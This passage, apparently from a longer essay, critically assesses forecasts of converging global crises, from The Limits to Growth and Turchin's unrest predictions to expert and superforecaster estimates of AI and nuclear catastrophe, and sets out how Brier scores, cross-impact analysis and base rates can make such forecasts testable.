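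Even the factor of four depends on a scale that Dasdan admits is somewhat arbitrary. If each grade were worth twice the one below it instead of ten times, the same grades would make AI only about 50 percent harder than nuclear rivalry. The order would be the same on either scale, but it depends on grades that Dasdan assigned himself. He grades enforcement as extreme because developers can copy software instantly and hide training runs. Someone who thinks inspectors could track the thousands of specialised chips that the largest runs need would grade it lower.

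Bank runs score as high as nuclear rivalry in the table, although deposit insurance has largely ended them among ordinary savers. They also fail one of the five conditions, because withdrawing is not always a depositor's best choice. A depositor who expects everyone else to stay calm does best to leave the money in the bank. This makes a bank run a stag hunt, a game that the political scientist Robert Jervis, whose work Dasdan cites, used to explain arms races between states. The framework is meant to separate traps that reassurance can resolve from those it can't, but here it groups the two kinds together.

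Dasdan's main evidence on weapons is the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks on such weapons. Two armies already fighting each other are the least likely pair to agree on limits, so treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons are a more relevant comparison. Dasdan thinks AI is harder to control by treaty than these weapons for eight reasons, including that its civilian and military uses are hard to separate and that it has no substitute. The second reason fits the ozone case, where having a substitute was a large part of why the agreement succeeded. His claim that newcomers can enter easily applies less well to the most capable systems, since so few companies can afford to build them.

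Dasdan's index multiplies its grades, so it correctly reflects something a simple ranking would miss, which is that removing any one condition brings the score to zero, however bad the others are. Deposit insurance, for example, ended most bank runs by removing the reason to be first in the queue, even though banks had just as many customers and just as much to lose. Tracking chips, which Dasdan thinks may be the most promising measure for AI, would only cut AI's score from 3,981 to about 2,500 by his formula if it made enforcement one grade easier.

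## How well can a converging crisis be forecast?

People have been forecasting converging crises for more than fifty years, and some of the forecasts are old enough to check. Checking one means asking what the forecaster predicted and by when, what happened, and whether a simple guess, such as "recent trends will continue", would have done as well. The last question matters because a correct forecast is only weak evidence for the theory behind it if people without the theory would have made the same forecast.

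### The Limits to Growth

In 1972, Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *The Limits to Growth*, based on World3, a computer model that linked population, food, industry, natural resources and pollution. They concluded that if existing trends continued, growth would end within a hundred years, most probably in a sudden and uncontrollable fall in population and industrial capacity. In the model's standard run, industry has to spend a growing share of its capital on extracting scarce resources, which leaves too little for factories and farms. Output per person peaks in the early decades of this century, and population peaks later. Meadows and her colleagues warned readers not to rely on the exact timing.

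The forecast covers the hundred years to 2072, so it is too early to say whether it was right. Researchers have instead checked whether the world is on the predicted path. Gaya Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, compared data on ten variables, including population, food and pollution, with four of the model's scenarios. The data fitted two of them best. In one, resources are twice as plentiful as in the standard run and pollution causes a collapse. In the other, technology improves fast enough for growth to stop without a collapse. The scenario in which people deliberately limit growth fitted worst.

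Nebel and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted the parameters of the *Limits to Growth* model until it matched the historical data as closely as possible. Their version still shows overshoot and collapse, with most peaks slightly higher and a few years later than in the original. They expect the decline to begin within about a decade. They caution against trusting the model after the peaks, because people would reorganise the economy once a decline began.

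Both comparisons test the part of the forecast that was easiest to get right. The scenarios barely differ until about 2020, and most things grow in all of them until then. A simple guess also does well over that period. The world was adding about 76 million people a year in 1972, and continuing at that rate would have given about 7.9 billion people in 2025, compared with an actual figure of about 8.2 billion. Only a correct forecast of the downturn would show that World3 predicts better than such a guess, and the downturn has not arrived. The 2025 cereal harvest was the largest on record, at about 3 billion tonnes.

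Economists have objected since the 1970s that World3 has no prices. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, and firms look for more of it, recycle it or use something else. A group at the University of Sussex showed in 1973 that small, steady improvements in finding resources and controlling pollution could remove the collapse from the model. Herrington's measure of pollution also matches the model only loosely, because World3 treats pollution as a poison that shortens lives and ruins soil, and she had to represent it with carbon dioxide and plastic production. Still, the version by Nebel and his co-authors has the merit of being testable, since anyone can see by the mid-2030s whether industrial output has peaked.

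### Beddington's perfect storm

In 2009 John Beddington, the British government's chief scientific adviser, warned of a "perfect storm" by 2030. With 8.3 billion people, he said, the world would need about 50 percent more food, 50 percent more energy and 30 percent more fresh water, while also coping with climate change. He expected shortages to bring unrest, cross-border conflict and mass migration.

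The world reached 8.3 billion people in 2026, four years earlier than Beddington expected. The other quantities have grown more slowly than he expected. Cereal production is about a fifth higher than in 2009, and energy use about a quarter higher. Water use has grown by a little under 1 percent a year, according to United Nations reports, or roughly 15 percent so far. These figures record what people used, so they can't show whether people needed less than Beddington thought or went without. Hunger figures help a little. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimates that 8.2 percent of people were undernourished in 2024, close to the share in 2010.

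Mass migration did come. The number of forcibly displaced people rose from about 43 million at the end of 2009 to about 123 million at the end of 2024. Wars and repression in countries such as Syria, Sudan, Ukraine, Myanmar and Venezuela caused most of the increase. Shortages of food and water were at most one of several causes.

Beddington took his percentages from projections that international bodies had already published, so simply repeating those projections would have given the same forecast. He added the claim that the three shortages would arrive together and worsen one another. The food and energy shocks of 2022 partly fit that claim. But he never said how large a shortage would count as a storm, so supporters and critics can disagree about whether 2022 was the storm or just a bad year. His date is still more than three years away, and they will be able to have the same disagreement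 when it arrives.

### Turchin's forecast for the 2010s

In February 2010 *Nature* published a letter in which Turchin predicted growing instability in the United States and western Europe over the next decade. He added that American instability had spiked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so another spike could be due around 2020. Those three peaks come from the database of American political violence that he described in 2012.

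Ten years later, Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, checked the letter's forecast against data up to 2018 from a commercial archive that counts anti-government demonstrations and riots, each with more than about a hundred people. Both kinds of event became roughly ten times as frequent in the United States after 2010. Britain followed the same pattern, and France, Italy and Spain also saw sharp rises. Violent unrest had been declining in these countries for 25 to 40 years before 2010, so a forecast that extended the recent trend would have been wrong. Turchin (2020) also posted the data and the model's code so that others could check the work.

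That is a success, and a better one than most forecasters of crisis can claim. But two other simple guesses would have worked as well. The first is the fifty-year rule in the letter itself. It needs no data on wages or elites, and it had worked for three of the last four dates, since the peak due around 1820 never came. Turchin and Korotayev warn against forecasting by counting the years since the last outbreak. They regard the fifty-year rhythm as a separate process, left out of their model, that was expected to make the pressure worse. But the rhythm and the pressure both pointed to the same outcome in the same decade, so that outcome can't show which was the better basis for a forecast. Before 2020, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias argued that the rhythm was enough to raise expectations of unrest "mildly", noting that Turchin had found it in Roman and French history but not in Chinese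 history.

The second guess starts from the financial crisis. In *Going to Extremes* (2016), the economists Funke, Schularick and Trebesch studied 20 advanced economies since 1870 and found that financial crises tend to bring more street protests and a larger vote for the far right. In 2010 the worst crisis since the 1930s was less than two years old. In *Peter Turchin's empty prophecies* (2023), the political economist William Davies makes this objection, writing that Turchin "lucked out" because the United States was already dividing under the strains of 2008. The European data support Davies. Unrest in the five countries had previously peaked at different times, but it rose in all of them together after 2010. A shared shock explains this more easily than domestic pressures that happened to mature at the same time.

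The type of unrest also matters, because Turchin's theory is mainly about violence. After 2010, peaceful demonstrations in the United States were five times as frequent as riots, whereas riots had dominated the spike of the 1960s.

### The harder test of 2017

In January 2017, after several people had asked for numbers, Turchin set out a stricter test in *A Quantitative Prediction for Political Violence in the 2020s*. He predicted that the United States would have more than 100 events of political violence in a five-year period, counting only those in which somebody died, and more than 5 deaths per million people. If violence did not exceed these thresholds by 2025, he wrote, the theory was wrong.

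Turchin (2026) wrote in *Revisiting a 2017 Prediction* that the prediction had come true because the latest five-year count had "just exceeded 100 events", but he did not mention the deaths.

The deaths threshold works out at about 1,700 people in a country of 340 million. No published count comes close.

| Source of the count | What it covers | Deaths per million people |
|---|---|---|
| Cato Institute | 79 murders in terrorist attacks, January 2020 to 10 September 2025 | 0.2 |
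| Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Research Tells Us about Political Violence* | Deaths from political violence since 2020, from the conflict monitor ACLED | 0.9 |
| Association of Health Care Journalists' *Political violence in the US is rising* (2026) | 96 deaths from terrorism and targeted violence in the first half of 2025, continued at that pace for five years | 2.8 |

Turchin's database also includes some rampage shootings that other counts leave out, so its total could be higher than any of these, but it would have to be nearly twice the highest to meet his threshold. He warned in 2017 that doctors now save many gunshot victims who would once have died, and that a single huge attack can account for most of the deaths. Both warnings are fair, but he knew of both problems when he chose the threshold.

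The events threshold is easier to reach than it looks because it is a raw count. The American population has more than tripled since 1920, so 100 events today is a much lower rate than 100 events then. A reader commenting on the 2017 post estimated that rampage shootings alone were already running at about 70 every five years by the database's standards. Seshat also still labels its *US Political Violence Database* a work in progress, especially for 2010 to 2025, and invites readers to suggest missing events. When a total only just passes 100, a few additions or deletions can change the result, and the people who decide on them work with the theory's author.

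Other evidence does show a rise in some kinds of political violence. CSIS's *Minnesota Attack Is the Latest in a Rising Wave of Political Violence* counts 25 attacks and plots by partisan extremists against American officials and candidates between 2016 and 2025, compared with two in the more than two decades before. According to the Stimson Center's *Is America Headed for Revolution?*, Turchin's database has seven assassinations from 2020 to 2024, more than at the peak of the 1960s and half as many as in the late 1860s.

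It is less clear that unrest peaked around 2020. The Intercept (2025) reports that Princeton University's Bridging Divides Initiative found that political violence had declined since the years around 2020, with relatively few incidents in 2024. But the 96 deaths in early 2025 came from more than 520 incidents, about 40 percent more incidents than a year earlier. Turchin and Korotayev had said that the forecast was for the whole decade rather than any single year. That is reasonable for a theory of slow pressures, but it makes a peak hard to check.

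Turchin's next forecasts should be easier to judge. His team plans to model twelve present-day states and publish predictions for the coming decades. Twelve countries would provide far more evidence than one, particularly if the models predict that some will stay calm. The longer-range forecast in *End Times* would be a poorer test. As Davies describes it, the model predicts that violence will die down in the 2020s and return around 2070, but simply adding fifty years to 2020 gives the same date.

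### Twyman's decade

In July 2014, the futurist Amon Twyman argued in *Convergent Risk, Social Futurism, and the Wave of Change* that people wrongly treat technological, environmental, economic and military risks as independent. He wrote that "after another decade of converging promise and risk", humanity would face a stark choice between using technology to solve its problems and being destroyed by it.

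The decade ended in 2024, but no event that year could have shown whether humanity was facing a stark choice, and Twyman gave no probability. Readers can check two of the essay's other claims. He thought the Western world would have great trouble getting through a second economic crisis within ten years. A crisis came in 2020, with the deepest worldwide recession since the Second World War, but most Western economies regained their earlier output within about two years. He also warned of confrontation in eastern Europe, where fighting had already begun when he wrote, and Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

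He also says that because the risks are interrelated, all of them are more likely than people believe. That follows only if the risks trigger one another, not if they merely share a cause.

The table scores the four forecasts, with Turchin's later test in a row of its own.

| Forecast | Could it fail? | Result by October 2026 | Simple guess that does as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Limits to Growth*, 1972 | Yes, by 2072 | On the path so far, but the downturn is still to come | Growth continues (so far) |
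| Beddington, 2009 | Hardly, since "storm" has no threshold | Demand grew more slowly than he said; displacement nearly tripled | The official projections he used |
| Turchin, 2010 | Yes, by 2020 | Correct | Unrest every fifty years, or unrest after a financial crash |
| Turchin, 2017 | Yes, by 2025 | Events just over the line, deaths apparently far below it | None needed |
| Twyman, 2014 | No | No result possible | None possible |

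The forecast with the most precise terms did worst. Turchin deserves more credit for the 2017 test than this suggests, because he alone among the four said in advance what result would prove him wrong.

### Worry and probability

Current estimates of a converging crisis come in two forms, which newspapers often confuse. The World Economic Forum and the United Nations ask people how worried they are, whereas forecasters give the probability that a specific event will happen by a specific date. Once that date has passed, anyone can score the forecast. The usual method is the *Brier score*, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happened, a forecast of 10 percent scores 0.81 and a forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09. A survey answer that rates the severity of war 6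 out of 7 can't be scored, because it doesn't predict a specific event.

The share of people who expect an event is not the probability that it will happen. Suppose a hundred people each think there is a 40 percent chance of a major war. If a pollster asks whether war is more likely than not, none of them will say yes. If each person's estimate rises to 60 percent, all of them will, so a 20-point change in opinion moves the poll result from 0 to 100 percent.

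The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 political and economic experts over two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the experts did worse on average than simple rules that extended recent trends. In later tournaments funded by American intelligence agencies, he found that some amateurs were consistently much better than others, and he called the top 2 percent *superforecasters*. Most of the questions they answered were resolved within about a year, so their record is little evidence of whether they can forecast events decades ahead.

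### What the tournaments show

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for four months to estimate the largest risks of the century. Participants had to explain their reasons and earned rewards for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks*. In the table, a catastrophe is an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

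| By 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

For AI and nuclear weapons, the experts are specialists in that danger. Four months of argument did little to bring the groups together.

These odds are high by the standards of ordinary life but low compared with those implied by the strong convergence argument. If the risk is spread evenly over the 78 years, the experts' 20 percent is 2.8 percent per decade, and the superforecasters' 9 percent is 1.2 percent. Someone who believes that a converging crisis is likely to kill a tenth of humanity within ten years is far more pessimistic than both groups. Expecting a long depression or a regional war does not conflict with either forecast, because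 the tournament's definition of a catastrophe excludes those events.

The questions also assign each disaster to a single cause. If a recession weakened governments, a war followed and nuclear weapons caused the deaths, a forecaster would have to count it as a nuclear catastrophe. The tournament therefore did not directly estimate the risk of convergence. Its participants could have allowed for the links between risks, but their answers don't show whether they did.

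By 2025 the Institute could score some of the short-term questions. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters badly. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and the experts 8.6 percent, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. Both groups were too optimistic about some climate technologies, such as cheap hydrogen. The Institute found that accuracy on these questions did not show whose long-range forecasts deserve more trust.

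A decade without a catastrophe would hardly help show whether the experts or the superforecasters are right, because it is almost equally likely either way. Its probability is 97.2 percent on the experts' estimate and 98.8 percent on the superforecasters'. Every forecast of a rare disaster has this problem. The best anyone can do is check forecasters on more frequent events that should come before the disaster.

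The Institute has done this in narrower studies. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), it asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that a nuclear catastrophe would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said 5 percent and the median superforecaster 1 percent. The Institute has also set up a standing panel that regularly answers questions about AI, which will build up a record of scores faster than a single tournament can.

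### Revising one probability in the light of another

A forecast of convergence has to include both the probability of each crisis and how much one crisis changes the chance of the next. *Cross-impact analysis*, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised in the 1960s, is a way of estimating these effects.

Suppose a forecaster thinks that in the next ten years there is a 30 percent chance of a severe world recession and a 10 percent chance that a large country will default on its debts. If the two are unrelated, the chance of both is 3 percent. But suppose she thinks the chance of default is 25 percent if the recession happens. The chance of both is then 7.5 percent (30 percent × 25 percent). These figures also determine the chances of only one event or neither.

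| | Default | No default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recession** | 7.5% | 22.5% | 30% |
| **No recession** | 2.5% | 67.5% | 70% |
| **Total** | 10% | 90% | 100% |

Her estimates imply two other probabilities that she may not have noticed. If there is no recession, the chance of a default is only 3.6 percent (2.5 out of 70). If the country defaults, the chance of a recession is 75 percent (7.5 out of 10).

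The method is most useful when her answers contradict each other. Suppose she had said that a recession would raise the chance of default to 50 percent. Then recession and default together would have a 15 percent chance, which is impossible if default has only a 10 percent chance in total, so she must revise at least one estimate. Perhaps she had pictured an ordinary decade when she said 10 percent. If she now puts the chance of default at 50 percent with a recession and 8 percent without one, her overall figure rises to 20.6 percent. Her estimate has roughly doubled without any new evidence, because she has taken the link between recession and default into account.

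With more events, a computer does the arithmetic. In the original procedure, it picks an event, uses a random draw to determine whether it happens, adjusts the probabilities of the others, and repeats this for each remaining event. After thousands of runs, an event's revised probability is the share of runs in which it happened.

Ten events require 90 conditional estimates, and the 28 risks in the UN survey would require hundreds. Even then, estimates for pairs don't determine the chance of three events happening together, which matters most to people who warn of convergence. A shared cause, such as rising interest rates, can also make the forecaster's table overstate how much preventing the recession would help prevent the default.

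In 2025, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute applied the method's basic step to a link between two of the most cited trends. It asked biosecurity experts and superforecasters for the yearly chance that people would cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI models matched a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Over ten years, those yearly chances compound to about 3 and 14 percent. Most of the experts expected AI to take until after 2030 to match the virologists, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it. They also thought that safeguards, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, would bring the yearly chance back to about 0.4 percent. These forecasts are opinions, but the outcome, the link and its strength are all specified, and anyone could check whether the condition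 has been met.

Some analysts think precise probabilities overstate what forecasters know. *Extended Scenario Bundle Analysis* (Pitz and Ferraz, 2026) develops a method that the game theorist Reinhard Selten and the political scientist Amos Perlmutter began in the 1970s. Experts list the parties to a crisis, their aims and fears, and the moves open to them, then rank the possible developments by likelihood in words instead of numbers. Others can inspect each assumption and see what follows from it. This suits diplomats who have to prepare for several possibilities. But rankings in words can't be given a Brier score, so nobody can tell whether the forecasts are improving.

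### A model that runs to 2075

A more ambitious attempt came from the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative in 2024. *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks in AI, climate, synthetic bio* examines how many catastrophes in close succession would put humanity on a path towards extinction. It combines five scenarios for the next fifty years: a technological boom that ends in collapse, a climate disaster, runaway AI, an escape of engineered organisms and a third world war. The researchers translated each scenario into growth rates for 19 indicators, such as trade and economic output, and projected the indicators to 2075.

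They report that the world economy usually recovers from a single catastrophe within 25 years, but does not recover from several around the middle of the period. This finding comes mostly from the assumptions, so it gives the strong convergence argument little support and can't show that recovery is impossible. In the single-catastrophe scenarios, growth generally slows and then picks up, following the pattern of the Great Depression. In the combined scenarios, the researchers made growth negative and allowed only a minimal rebound before 2075. For the worst case, they increased the damage by up to another 30 percent.

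The number of catastrophes needed also changes within the paper. It is three to five in the abstract and two or more in the conclusion. In the discussion it is five to seven if the damage from each catastrophe adds up, and fewer if catastrophes multiply one another's effects.

The answer depends heavily on how strongly catastrophes are assumed to worsen one another. Suppose the first catastrophe costs the world 10 percent of its output. If each later one does the same damage, it takes seven to lose 70 percent. If each does twice as much damage as the one before, it takes three (10 + 20 + 40). The two sides of the convergence debate disagree about how strong this interaction is, and the researchers chose a value instead of estimating it from data.

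The paper models only economic growth, so its references to extinction go well beyond its results. It doesn't model deaths, and a country can lose most of its output without losing all its people. Some of the details are also hard to believe. In the world war scenario, a nuclear winter in 2070 brings "an 80% reduction in 2025-level GDP", yet output is back to about its 2025 level by 2075. If the reduction leaves a fifth of 2025 output, the economy would have to grow about 38 percent a year for five years.

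The researchers write that they are modelling a set of if-then conditions, not trying to predict the future. Read that way, the model shows that the case for alarm depends on the interaction effect, and someone ought to measure that effect. The model gives no probabilities for any of the scenarios, so a government can't use it to judge how much to worry.

### What a testable forecast must state

Most of the forecasts above went wrong in ways a careful writer could have avoided. A forecast of convergence is testable if it specifies five things.

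A forecaster should choose an outcome that an outsider can look up, such as "world output per person falls by more than 5 percent in a single year". If the forecast uses words like "storm", "stark choice" or "breakdown", both sides can claim they were right. She should also name the data source in advance, preferably one that her own team doesn't compile.

A forecast of a crisis "within ten years" must count from a fixed date. A forecaster who gives a 25 percent chance of a crisis by the end of 2036, and thinks the risk is the same every year, should lower that chance to about 13 percent if no crisis has occurred by the end of 2031. If she still says 25 percent "in the next ten years" then, she has moved the deadline to 2041.

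Someone forecasting a convergence has to say which crisis will worsen which, and by how much, because a single enormous shock could also cause an economic decline. For example, the forecaster could claim that a war between two large economies would raise the chance of a world recession within two years from 20 to 60 percent, or that a second shock will do more damage if it arrives within a year of the first than if it arrives five years later. We would not expect that difference if the shocks only shared a cause.

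The **base rate** is how often the outcome has happened before. World output per person has not fallen by more than 5 percent in any year since 1950, and even in 2020 it fell by only about 4 percent. A traditional rule for events that have never happened adds one imaginary case in which the event occurred and one in which it didn't. That gives a chance of 1 in 78 per year, or about 12 percent over a decade. A longer record that included the 1930s and 1940s would give a higher figure. Whichever figure a forecaster starts from, she has to explain why the converging trends justify a different one. If she forecasts 25 percent for the decade and no such fall happens, her Brier score is 0.06 (lower is better), against 0.01 for someone who used the 12 percent base rate. If the fall does happen, she scores 0.56 and the other person 0.77.

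Writers on convergence readily list what would make them more worried, and almost any bad news qualifies. A forecaster should also write down beforehand what good news would lower her estimate of the risk, and by how much, because afterwards she can always find a reason to dismiss it. She might cut her estimate by a third if a major trade route closes and fewer than ten governments respond with export bans, or if two large shocks hit the same region within a year and the damage is no greater than the sum of what each usually causes. She should also report any statistical warning sign together with its record of false alarms.
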